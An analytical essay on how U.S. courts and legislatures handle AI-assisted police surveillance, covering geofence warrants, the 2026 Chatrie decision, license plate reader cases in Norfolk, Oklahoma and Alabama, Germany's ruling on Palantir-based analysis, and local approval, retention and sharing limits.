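In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron proposed that courts evaluate the surveillance technology rather than the particular investigation. Courts would ask how much the technology can capture, how easily police can extend it to more people, and what it costs to use. If it makes broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible, police would need a warrant whenever they used it. Courts would not have to count days or add up observations, and Kerr's questions about grouping and remedy would mostly not arise. The drawback is that police would need a warrant even for a brief and harmless use.

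Cost alone can also serve as the test. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani compared the hourly cost of following someone by different methods, and suggested that a method at least ten times cheaper than its predecessor violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Their rule directly applies Alito's point about large teams of agents, and it is easy to use. AI processing of Rochester's body camera footage costs about a three-hundredth as much as human viewing, which is far beyond that ratio. But the rule covers too much. A computer finds a fingerprint match for far less than a tenth of what it would cost a clerk with a filing cabinet, and few people think police need a warrant for that. Rehnquist addressed this kind of argument in *Knotts* when he wrote that the Court had never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality.

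In *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2020), Matthew Tokson read decades of Supreme Court decisions and concluded that three factors largely explained them: how intimate the place or thing is, how much information police seek, and how much the investigation costs them. The beeper in *Knotts* revealed one trip on public roads and still required officers, cars and a helicopter, so it scores low on intimacy and amount and high on cost. The phone records in *Carpenter* are at the opposite extreme on all three. Under this test, a short look into a bedroom can be a search because the place is intimate, and collecting a year of street footage can be one because of the amount of information.

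This is a better account of the cases than duration alone, but it only partly answers Kerr. The factors can conflict, as they did in Baltimore, where the planes collected an enormous amount of information but showed each person as a single pixel. The appeal judges split eight to seven, which suggests the test gives officers little guidance, although, as Alito pointed out, an officer who is unsure can always ask for a warrant.

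### Why AI makes the question sharper

In the court cases, people assembled the observations. Baltimore's contractor employed between 15 and 25 analysts, and aimed to deliver a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. The programme helped with about 200 cases. If the analysts worked 40-hour weeks for the six months of flights, each case took roughly 80 to 130 hours of labour. Because tracing took so much labour, the city could trace only a few of the people it photographed.

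The practical protection that Alito described always came from a shortage of police time, and AI analysis removes most of that shortage because a query to an index takes seconds. Ginsburg wrote about what a person who knew all of another's travels could deduce. A language model with access to the same records can write out those deductions, including wrong ones, for anyone on whom the police hold enough data.

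Software also weakens the protection that gaps in the record give people. The Baltimore judges split partly over whether analysts could match a dot to the same person after a night without flights. Software that compares clothing, vehicle features and habits across cameras routinely attempts such matches. Some will be wrong, so a mosaic may include another person's movements. None of the opinions discusses this danger at length.

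AI also makes it harder to say when the search happens. In *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case, it happened when police accessed the records. A program that looks for cars travelling together has to compare everyone's movements before it shows an officer anything. Police may have searched every driver, or only those named in the alert. Under the first reading, the program would be unlawful without a warrant covering the whole population, which no judge could write. Under the second, police could analyse everyone's movements as long as they looked at only a few of the results.

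The mosaic theory concerns the whole of one person's movements, so it also fails to cover some of the most worrying uses of surveillance. If an officer uses software to identify a thousand people at a single demonstration against the government, the police learn only one fact about each person, which is too little to form a mosaic, but they now have a list of the government's opponents. In Fourth Amendment cases on cameras and plate readers, courts have to address these uses by other means.

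### Germany: the analysis itself as the intrusion

In 1983, the year of *Knotts*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people have a right to decide how their personal data is used, known as the right to informational self-determination. It reasoned that under automatic data processing no piece of data is trivial any more, because its importance depends on what the state can link it to. Each further use of the data therefore needs its own legal basis, whether or not somebody saw the data in public.

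On 16 February 2023 the court applied this to police software, in a judgment on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Both laws allowed police to link their stored databases and analyse them automatically, including to prevent serious crimes that nobody had yet begun to commit. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year on hessenDATA, a platform from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had not yet used its power. The complainants did not have to show that police had prosecuted them.

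The judges identified two burdens on the people in the databases. First, police were reusing data, often for a purpose other than the one for which they had collected it. Second, the analysis was itself a burden, because linking records can produce new knowledge about a person and, with enough data, something close to a full profile. This second point is premise 3 of the mosaic theory, but the court treated the act of analysis as the intrusion and made the legislature responsible for limiting it.

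In the court's view, how strict the limits must be depends on the kind and amount of data, whether it includes witnesses and bystanders, and whether officers may run open-ended searches or only simple comparisons. It noted that self-learning systems can be especially intrusive because they may develop their own patterns instead of applying an officer's, and people may then be unable to trace how a result came about. If a law permits far-reaching analysis, police may use it only to protect especially important interests such as life, limb or liberty, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature that narrowly restricts the data and methods may set a lower threshold. Neither state had restricted them enough, so both provisions failed.

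Kerr's questions have different answers under this approach. Judges examine what the statute allows police to do to everybody, so they don't count the days in one investigation. The law must state in advance which databases police may combine, so judges don't have to decide which observations to group. The immediate remedy is to strike down or suspend the power, whether or not a prosecutor ever uses the results. The court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse's stay in force under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, and Hesse passed a revised version that year.

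The German test is hardly more exact than Tokson's, since "sufficiently specific danger" and "especially important interests" also leave room for dispute. But a German legislature has to settle much of that dispute before police use the software, while an American officer may learn years later, at a defendant's hearing, that she conducted a search. Even then, a court may still admit the evidence under the good-faith exception. An appeals court did so in Carpenter's case, upholding his conviction in 2019 after he had won in the Supreme Court.

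## Deciding whether a camera search needs a warrant

When the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, American judges had no agreed way to apply the mosaic theory. The case concerned phones, but drivers, police forces and camera companies have since argued about what the decision means for plate readers. By late November, federal judges had reached opposite conclusions.

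### The three steps of the geofence warrant

The officers investigating the Midlothian robbery had footage of a man who seemed to be talking on his phone, but no suspect. They asked a magistrate for a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The U.S. Supreme Court described three steps:

1. Google handed over anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., half an hour either side of the robbery. This produced 19 users.
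2. Officers chose nine of the 19, and Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., still without names but now wherever they had gone.
3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

The magistrate approved every step of the search once, at the start. The warrant required officers only to "attempt to narrow down the list" and gave no criteria for doing so. They first asked for the fuller data and account details of all 19 people, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The final nine included people whose data showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

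Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### Why the Court refused to set a time limit

Six justices held that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer. Police who can pick the place and the hour can also find out who went to a gun show or a political rally. The mosaic theory would not cover the rally, because it protects what many movements reveal in combination.

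Kagan also said that the Fourth Amendment had never required a minimum amount of intrusion. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI's recording of only 18 minutes of conversation in *Katz* was also a search. She added that a time limit would raise the counting problems Kerr found in the mosaic theory, such as whether an officer could take six hours of data, pause for half an hour and take six more.

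Kagan's reasoning about the database matters most for cameras. Google held a record of everywhere a phone had been, and police, who knew when the crime had happened, chose two hours from it. She called this choice "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit" on its power.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. He asked instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Because Chatrie could edit, export and delete the data, Gorsuch treated it as Chatrie's property and concluded that police searched it when they made Google look through it. This approach protects phone users well but offers drivers little, because they cannot edit or delete police photographs of their cars. Only five justices joined Kagan's reasoning, and a driver who took a plate reader case to the Supreme Court would probably need all five, unless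 a dissenter changed sides.

Justice Alito's dissent, parts of which Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined, distinguished the case from *Carpenter* because the data covered two hours, the circle centred on a public place, and users had to switch Location History on. He objected that the majority had set no boundary for its ruling, since card payments and shopping histories can reveal just as much about a person but fall outside the Fourth Amendment. He also thought the Court should never have taken the case, partly because Google had moved the data onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

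The ruling remains relevant after Google's change because many other apps still collect location data. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose customers could now expect police to get a warrant before obtaining that data.

### What the Court left open

The justices decided only that a search had taken place, and left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third steps were unlawful because no magistrate had decided whether officers had probable cause for the additional data.

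Chatrie also objects to the first step, because Google had to search every user's records to find the phones inside the circle. He compares this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one may hold contraband. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that if courts accepted this argument, it would also rule out warrants for all the phones that connected to one mast, or for everyone who typed a particular search term. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, already regards geofence warrants as general warrants.

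Camera networks allow a similar search to a geofence, but for cars. A Flock user can call up every photograph that one camera took during a given period. If courts ever require a warrant for that, they will face the question now before the Fourth Circuit, because police have no probable cause against most of the drivers in the pictures.

### Does Chatrie reach camera networks?

For phones, *Chatrie* has largely replaced the mosaic theory. Judges no longer need to decide how many days of records amount to a search, because any amount does. If courts applied this rule to all surveillance, the number of photographs would not matter in camera cases. One photograph of a car on a public street is not a search, so a thousand would not be one either, and a camera company could use Kagan's reasoning against drivers.

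But her reasoning did depend on quantity. She counted two hours of data as a search because police could take them from a record of all a person's movements. Courts would therefore measure how much data is in the database police can reach, and no longer how much they take out. This seems the best reading of the opinion because it explains both why two hours were enough and why the Court did not question ordinary security cameras. David Gray and Danielle Citron had proposed a similar approach.

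On that reading, drivers have a good argument. Plate readers record everyone, suspect or not, and let police look up past movements with a few clicks. The Court has also said three times, counting the concurrences in *Jones*, that *Knotts* covered only a rudimentary beeper. Five justices in *Jones* thought long-term tracking of a car was a search, even though the car stayed in public view. According to the Washington Examiner's *Flock off*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Institute for Justice, a law firm that brings constitutional cases, think *Chatrie* could affect plate readers and facial recognition.

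Flock Safety, the plate reader company, also has a good argument. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* points out that a car on a public road is already open to view, and that an alert about a listed plate does not follow anyone continuously. The company attributes the *Jones* ruling to the physical attachment of the tracker, which was the majority's ground. *Chatrie* gives Flock better support, because two of Kagan's points there do not apply to a camera on a pole. She distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper stayed on public roads, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. She also stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal.

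So the outcome depends on how close a particular network comes to recording all of a driver's movements, which is a question of fact.

### Norfolk: 176 cameras and "not today"

The fullest evidence comes from Norfolk, Virginia, where two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in October 2024. Flock tried to join the case to defend its product. The judge refused because the company had applied too late, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents the drivers.

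The figures appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), which Judge Mark Davis issued in January, five months before *Chatrie*. Norfolk's police had 176 Flock cameras, which Davis treated as 75 clusters because up to four cameras may stand at one intersection. They could also see data from 43 cameras run by other owners. The city covers 66 square miles and has about 1,700 miles of road. The police kept records for 30 days until July 2025, when a state law cut the period to 21 days, but officers could download records and keep them longer.

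Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed the two drivers' cars about 475 and 325 times. The city said these totals included duplicates taken seconds apart, while the drivers said the totals left out photographs showing only part of the plate. Complete matches came to two or three a day. On days with more than one match, the matches were on average 45 to 50 minutes apart, and 3.5 miles apart for one driver and 2.5 for the other. Both cars were among the 5% the system recorded most often.

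Davis separated the collection of the photographs from any later query. The drivers could challenge collection because the cameras photographed them every time they passed, but they could not challenge queries because police had never looked up either car outside the lawsuit. He still considered what a query could have revealed, and found that it could not reconstruct the whole of a driver's movements. He compared the system to the Baltimore aerial photographs covered by a black sheet with 75 holes. The cell phone in *Carpenter* produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day as the cameras did.

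The drivers argued that police could fill the gaps between sightings with other evidence. Davis answered that the more police work it takes to build a path, the less one can say that the cameras captured it. That is sensible if officers have to interview neighbours and follow suspects, but less so if software can infer the path. The drivers' experts had used computer modelling to suggest likely routes, which Davis thought were very different from recorded ones. He did not consider how being able to infer routes easily may change what a network of this size reveals.

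He refused to say where the line lies, and said only that Norfolk had not crossed it "today". In a footnote he accepted that a city with cameras on corner after corner might come close to the tracking in *Jones*. He also relied on Virginia's statute, which limits the purposes of searches and sharing with out-of-state agencies, as some evidence of the privacy the public expects.

*Chatrie* weakens one part of this opinion. Davis wrote that the constitutional concern was tracking nearly all of a person's movements, and that reconstructing a single route was not enough. Kagan held in *Chatrie* that a single afternoon of data was enough when it came from a phone. Davis's findings about blind spots and public roads still stand.

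### Oklahoma and Alabama

Most judges before *Chatrie* agreed with Davis, though some were uneasy. In his *Opinion and Order* in a robbery case, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult". A legal blog post, *N.D.Ohio*, reproduces his comparison with other prosecutions, in which police had relied on two images, three locations or about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. He admitted the evidence but described the records as a "qualitative leap forward" and warned that prosecutors take a risk when they rely on such data without a warrant.

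A judge in Oklahoma then excluded such evidence. In May 2026 a Tulsa County deputy saw a Mazda with a California plate, followed it and searched the plate in Flock. The search returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The deputy stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for changing lanes without signalling, and prosecutors charged her in a methamphetamine case. On 1 October Judge Sara Hill excluded the Flock records. 404 Media reported that she also excluded what the deputy had found in the car.

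Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that Judge Hill called the Flock network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". According to Smalley's *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (2026), she relied heavily on *Chatrie* but required a warrant for only some plate reader searches. The facts favored the driver, because the deputy had no reason to suspect her except where her plate came from, and he could search cameras far outside his county.

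In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill's decision. The defendant, whom prosecutors accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had read it and asked Lewis to exclude plate reader evidence. Lewis held that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, and that a camera provides only a "snapshot" of a passing car. He also objected that Hill had reasoned from what the network might become, comparing its growth to a fleet of drones over a city. He thought a court should rule on the facts as they are.

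Lewis is right that a judge should not exclude evidence because of cameras that nobody has installed, since those cameras are not part of the case. His snapshot argument is less convincing, because a month's history reveals things that a single photograph does not. Hill had evidence of fifty sightings and did not need to rely on the drones.

Neither decision binds other judges. Flock told *The Washington Post* that it expects the government to appeal Hill's ruling and win. Federal prosecutors can appeal the exclusion of evidence before trial, while a defendant whose motion fails usually must wait until after conviction, so the Oklahoma case could reach an appeals court before the Alabama one. The Norfolk drivers kept open a separate argument for appeal, that courts should apply the ordinary meaning of "search". In *Commonwealth v. Church* in 2025, a Virginia appeals court had already found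 Norfolk's cameras less intrusive than phone records or the Baltimore planes.

*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026), published two weeks before the Alabama decision was reported, argues that recent federal and state cases point towards plate readers being unconstitutional. They may, but on balance the decided cases still support the opposite view.

### The same number of sightings, with different answers

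A phone that reports its location every two minutes produces 60 location points in two hours. Norfolk's cameras, at two or three sightings of a car a day, produce 42 to 63 points in 21 days. The Oklahoma deputy found a similar number.

| Case | Period | Points | What the records cover | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | 127 days | 12,898 | Wherever the phone went | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | 2 hours | About 60 | Wherever the phone went | Yes |
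| Norfolk | 21 days | 42 to 63 | 75 places on public roads | No |
| Oklahoma | A month | More than 50 | Roads in several states | Yes |

The number of location records therefore cannot decide these cases. A city will point out that its cameras record a driver only occasionally. Twenty-one days contain 15,120 two-minute intervals, and Norfolk's cameras recorded the driver in about 0.3% to 0.4% of them. Google's data could include a record for every such interval in the two hours at issue in Chatrie. A random two-hour window from Norfolk's records would contain about 0.2 sightings on average, and most windows would contain none. The cameras also do not show where the driver stopped between sightings or whether she went indoors.

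Drivers will answer that the records are revealing because they are spread over three weeks. Two hours on a Monday cannot show a habit, but a few points over three weeks can, such as the same car passing a junction near a mosque every Friday at noon. Davis replied to this kind of example that a lawful camera outside a church would also show who attends, and that one such fact is not the whole of a life. That reply works for a single camera that police have put up for a reason, but it works less well with 75 clusters, because police can choose a person first and then choose which place to check.

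Phone records show what somebody did on a particular afternoon, including indoors, while plate records show where a car regularly goes. *Chatrie* settles the law on phone records. For plate records, coverage and retention matter more than the number of points. A network that crosses state lines or keeps records for three years, as New Jersey's agencies are allowed to, is in a weaker legal position than Norfolk's.

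### An order of questions for a judge

A judge who has to rule on a camera search can take the points in this order:

1. *What kind of record did police obtain?* If a company gave them phone location data, *Chatrie* makes it a search whatever the period, and the judge can go straight to the fifth question.
2. *What did officers do with the cameras?* An alert about a stolen car gives one place and time. A request for a car's history gives a series, and a request for every car at a junction resembles the first step of a geofence warrant.
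3. *What could the system have revealed?* The parties should produce the number and position of the cameras, the sightings per day, the gaps, the retention period, and the other agencies' cameras that officers could search. They should also say whether the software can recognise a car without its plate or suggest its route.
4. *Do those records approach the whole of a person's movements, or reach inside private places?* If they do neither, most current rulings allow the search without a warrant.
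5. *If it was a search, did police have a valid warrant or an exception?* *Chatrie* left the exception for emergencies alone. If the warrant had several stages, the judge should check who decided whom to investigate further at each one.
6. *If police broke the rule, should the court exclude the evidence?*

Answering the third question requires evidence that defendants rarely have. Schmidt and Arrington obtained it through more than a year of litigation, with help from experts.

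### Is new analysis of old footage a new search?

Courts have not settled whether police need a warrant to search stored body camera footage for something new. Suppose an officer lawfully enters a flat after an emergency call, and her camera records the rooms. A year later, a detective asks an AI system to find every recording that shows a particular man or a certain brand of pill bottle. Police made the recording lawfully, but nobody had looked for those things at the time.

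Using software to search recorded footage is arguably not a search in the legal sense, because the police already have the footage and an officer may watch her own recording twice. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an officer who was lawfully in a flat searched it when he moved a stereo to read its serial numbers, but that writing down numbers in plain view would not have been a seizure. Software that reads a label already visible in the picture moves nothing. On this view, a system that finds a face is only doing what a person watching the footage could do more slowly.

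However, lawfully possessing something does not always give police the right to examine it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone they lawfully took from someone they arrested. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit found that accessing stored images was a search, even though the programme that took them had ended. Justice Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie* also supports treating later steps separately, since she wanted a magistrate to approve each request for more information about a person. But the phone in *Riley* held private material that police had never seen, and the Baltimore images covered nearly everyone outdoors, while an archive of body camera footage covers only the places officers went.

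Courts would be making new law here, but they could reasonably distinguish between three uses. Summarising one recording for the case that produced it adds little to what the officer already saw. Running one person's face through an archive like Rochester's 90,000 recordings is closer to the Baltimore search, at least for people police meet often. For someone who lives on the street, for example, the archive may show where they slept, and with whom, over several years. Footage from inside homes deserves the most protection, because the resident let the officer in for one purpose and the search serves another.

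### What a warrant cannot do

Even a clear warrant rule would leave large gaps. The best known is the good-faith exception, which covers officers who relied on a warrant. Seven Fourth Circuit judges thought that police had searched Chatrie's data. Most of them found the warrant defective, but most also thought that the exception applied, so he lost. The UNC School of Government expects him to lose again, as Carpenter did after his own victory. The exception gives police a reason to ask for a warrant, but they may face no consequences if it is badly drafted.

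Standing, the rule that only someone with a real injury may sue, blocks many of the remaining cases. Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the photographs but not the queries, and a federal court in Illinois had divided a similar lawsuit the same way. The city then argued that photographs nobody looks at reveal nothing. Law-abiding drivers could therefore sue only over the photographs, which the city called harmless, while people whose plates police have searched usually never find out. A warrant requirement also does not cover data that an agency buys, a practice *Chatrie* did not address.

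The courts are also slow. The Supreme Court decided *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* each seven years after the police had obtained the data, and Google had already abandoned the system at issue in *Chatrie* by then. Norfolk's case was quicker, at about 15 months from filing to judgment, but the retention period changed before the judgment. Davis ruled on the cameras in his record, so if the city puts up another hundred, someone will have to sue again to challenge them.

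## Approving a system and limiting its use by law

A city council or state legislature can decide whether police may have a camera network, and on what terms, before any case reaches a court. To do that, its members have to know what the police already use, and many do not.

### Finding out what is already there

Alexandria, Virginia, had used license plate readers for two years when its mayor, Alyia Gaskin, asked the city manager in June 2025 how many there were and whether federal agencies could see the data. The city had 67 cameras. Gaskin wrote that her council colleagues had also asked and had received no answer. Falayi (2026), in *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests*, found the exchange among thousands of public documents. In the small town of Bridgewater, the town manager asked the state police what happened to photographs after 21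 days. The state police referred him to the town's police chief, who had signed the contract.

An inventory prepared in advance lists each system, its vendor and cost, the camera locations, which functions are switched on, who can search the data and how long the data is kept. Virginia now requires police to publish part of this information every year, including the number of cameras and searches and the agencies that have access.

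Where there is no inventory, residents can build one with public records requests. In Elkton, Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people, a network engineer named Zachary Caudle noticed three Flock cameras that had been up for two years. He told WVTF that whenever he got two questions answered, "five more would pop up" (*As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back*, 2026). He brought more than 70 residents to a council meeting in July 2026, and the council voted to remove the cameras.

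The contract matters as much as the number of cameras, because a city can own its data and still have little control over what the vendor does with it. Sedro-Woolley, a city in Washington State, kept all rights in its footage under its contract with Flock. But Flock's default terms also grant the company a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence, according to Fortune (2026), and Boston's police demanded changes so that they could restrict sharing.

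Even under a good contract, a system's settings can allow uses that the agency did not approve. A report from the City of Berkeley (2026) describes a California city where a "statewide lookup" feature had been on for 29 of 30 cameras since installation, without the police department's approval. An agency that keeps an inventory of its systems therefore needs someone to recheck their settings after each software update.

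### Approval ordinances

An approval ordinance moves this work ahead of the purchase. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first one in 2016. About two dozen American cities and counties have followed, many of them adapting a model bill from the ACLU. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The police write an impact report on what the technology does, where they will use it, what it costs and whom it is likely to affect. They attach a draft policy for its use.
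2. They publish both documents, and the council holds a public hearing. In Oakland, California, a commission of residents reviews them first.
3. The council votes. Under the model bill it may approve a system only if the benefits outweigh the costs, including the cost to civil liberties.
4. The police report every year on how they used the system, what it cost and any breaches of the policy. The council can then change or withdraw its approval.
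5. Residents can sue if the police skip a step.

The model bill also requires a vote before police apply for outside money, borrow equipment or put an approved system to a new use, because police can gain a surveillance power without buying anything.

A trial is one way to approve a system for limited use. Edmonton, in Canada, ran the first police trial of body cameras with facial recognition until the end of 2025, using a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers received no live alerts, and investigators reviewed the results later. According to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), a former chair of the camera maker's own ethics board condemned the trial for going ahead without enough public debate. San Francisco law allows trials under Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024. Police may use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before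 they send the city's elected board a policy for it. By then officers have come to rely on the system, so if the board refuses, it has to take away a tool they already use.

When an agency gets a system through a grant or gift, there is no budget vote on it, as with the donated drones in Camden County. The US Department of Justice recently awarded Spokane County, Washington, almost $1 million for AI that indexes body camera footage.

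An ordinance may not cover a system that runs on private cameras. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited police facial recognition to searches for particular suspects in serious cases and required reports to the council. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that a local nonprofit, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on its own camera network and sending alerts to officers' phones. Because the police had not bought the system, nobody had asked the council to vote on it. More than 1,000 businesses now use Flock's plate readers, and any of them may be able to share what its cameras record.

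Police can also get around a ban on a system by using another agency's access to it. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and officers later asked other agencies to run searches for them. An ordinance can prevent this only if it covers search results as well as equipment.

### What the cameras do for crime

A council that weighs benefit against intrusion needs an estimate of the benefit, but police usually offer individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reported that officers credited plate readers with helping to find the body of the suspect in a December 2025 shooting at Brown University. Such cases show that the cameras can help, but they don't show how many searches found nothing or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. Flock advises police to tell councils that "a single recovered vehicle can often exceed the annual cost of a camera", but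 this comparison is right only for vehicles that police would not have recovered without the camera.

Controlled studies have found smaller benefits from plate readers than the cases suggest. In a randomised experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues identified 30 small areas with a lot of crime in Alexandria and neighbouring Fairfax County, and sent patrols with plate readers to half of them. Crime did not fall measurably more there than in the other half. In Mesa, Arizona, researchers randomly assigned stretches of road to patrols with readers, patrols that checked plates by hand, or no extra patrols. The readers let officers check many more plates and find more stolen cars. Car theft fell for a short time on the roads where officers checked by hand, but not on those with readers.

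These experiments tested only whether a few license plate readers on patrol cars deter crime. Today's fixed networks mainly help detectives after a crime. In a 2019 article, Christopher Koper and Lum studied that use in one city's large network and found signs that police solved more car thefts and robberies, although the size and statistical strength of the effect varied. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helps solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who had overseen the research behind that figure later told 404 Media that police departments' data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

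There is much more evidence on ordinary street cameras. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks and where staff watched the screens, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. AI analysis might extend the benefit of live monitoring to cameras that nobody watches, but most of these evaluations predate it.

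Vermont required its police to report the results of using license plate readers, and the totals were small. Officers used the readers to find two missing cars in 2013 and one missing person in 2014, according to Vermont Public (2016), while the number of stored scans grew by 9.3% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2015. Vermont had few readers by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about a dense network. Councils elsewhere can still ask how many people a system recorded and how many cases it helped solve that would otherwise have stayed open.

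Plate readers also intrude on some people more than others. Steven Keener, a criminologist at Christopher Newport University who studied camera locations in the Hampton Roads region of Virginia, told WTVR (2026) that people in predominantly Black or very poor neighbourhoods there are "far more surveilled" than others. The way police choose sites may help explain this. Under its plate reader policy, Henrico County, Virginia, put cameras at entry points, at traffic bottlenecks and where data showed crime. Cameras placed using crime data go where police already record the most crime, and they then produce more records there.

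### Permit, restrict or ban

People who have looked at the same evidence take three main positions.

One approach is to permit police AI under a policy that each force sets for itself. The R Street Institute favours AI on body cameras with human checks on its output, and most police chiefs take a similar view of plate readers. Supporters argue that the tools save time and find missing children, that abuse is the fault of individual officers, and that a local force can change its policy faster than a legislature can amend a statute. In line with this approach, the company Flock suggested in August 2026 that police keep records for seven days and audit their own searches. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice (2026) called this "window dressing" because police can ignore the suggestion and the staff who review searches have too little time. His objection is strong wherever the same people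 write, apply and check the policy.

Those who would permit these systems only under strict rules want the limits written into binding law and enforced by an outside body. Denver dropped the camera company Flock in February 2026 and hired a competitor, Axon, under new rules on retention and on sharing with federal authorities, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The Institute for Justice wants to require police to get a warrant before searching the cameras' records. Strict rules keep most of the benefit if officers follow them, but enforcing them depends on somebody noticing violations.

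Opponents of the cameras who want a ban argue that a record of everyone's journeys is dangerous whoever holds it today. Dan Carney, a resident of Fairfax County, told officials that the federal government would use the data against the public whatever the county intended. A ban does not depend on officers' honesty or on who wins the next election. But police would lose the cameras' help in solving cases, and they could still ask a neighbour who has cameras.

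Much of the dispute over license plate readers is about whether rules will hold when a powerful agency wants to break them, and no study of car theft can settle that. But a legislature can settle part of the dispute by restricting searches of past journeys, which depend on stored records, while allowing alerts about wanted cars, which don't. New Hampshire does this by requiring police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle.

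### Purpose limits

In 2025, lawmakers in at least 16 states proposed rules for license plate readers, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia passed any, according to Stateline's *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws*. California's governor vetoed a bill. Virginia's statute is detailed enough to illustrate each kind of limit.

The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* allows police to use plate readers to investigate a suspected crime under state or local law, to look for missing people and people associated with human trafficking, or to receive alerts about listed vehicles and people. Immigration offences are federal, so investigating them is not among these purposes. The law sets no threshold of seriousness, so police may use the readers to investigate a petty theft as well as a murder. The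 German constitutional court, by contrast, limited far-reaching analysis to protecting especially important interests such as life and liberty.

Officers must enter a specific purpose, the type of offence and a case number before searching. WVTF (2026) reported that on 1 July 2025, the day the law took effect, Norfolk officers made nearly 900 searches for one fleeing car and gave reasons that included "123" and "inv". Looking for the car was lawful because the driver had hit an officer. But a supervisor cannot tell a lawful search from an unlawful one if both list "123" as the reason, so a purpose limit works only if the software rejects such entries or somebody checks them.

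The statute's penalties are stronger than those under the Fourth Amendment. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and prosecutors may not use evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules on purposes or sharing. The statute has no good-faith exception. It may therefore protect a driver in Virginia better than the Constitution does, if she can find out that a search took place.

### Retention limits

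At Norfolk's rate of two or three sightings a day, a system would hold about 18 records of a regular driver under a seven-day retention limit, about 50 under Virginia's 21-day limit, and about 2,700 under New Jersey's three-year limit.

Police object that short retention periods leave cases unsolved. The Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Success Stories from Virginia* lists examples that a limit of eight hours or eight days would have affected. In one, a search four days after a burglary identified a car seen on security footage. In another, officers searched the full 30 days of records and found that a trailer thief was using several false plates. An eight-hour limit would have prevented the burglary search, but an eight-day limit would not. A legislature needs to know the age of the records that solved cases, across all cases. Vermont's statute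 comes close by requiring an annual figure for the average age of the records that police request.

Virginia's limit on keeping data is weaker for downloaded records. The law requires all data to be destroyed after 21 days so that neither the vendor nor the police can recover it, except that police must keep data in a continuing investigation, prosecution or lawsuit until the case and any appeals are over. Officers may download records for a permitted purpose, and the vendor's automatic deletion does not remove those copies. If an investigation ends without charges, someone in the department has to remember to delete the copies from every computer that holds them.

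The penalties do not cover this failure well. The rule that bars unlawful evidence applies to improper searches, downloads and sharing, but not to records that police kept too long. Police can also lawfully keep a driver's movements on file for years during an investigation with no deadline.

### Sharing limits

Bridgewater's five cameras photograph more than 60,000 vehicles a month. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism reported in WVTF (2025) that outside agencies had accessed the town's data 6.9 million times in 12 months. A nationwide search covers every participating town, so probably few of those officers were interested in Bridgewater. But each search still gave an agency that the town council had never discussed access to data on the town's drivers.

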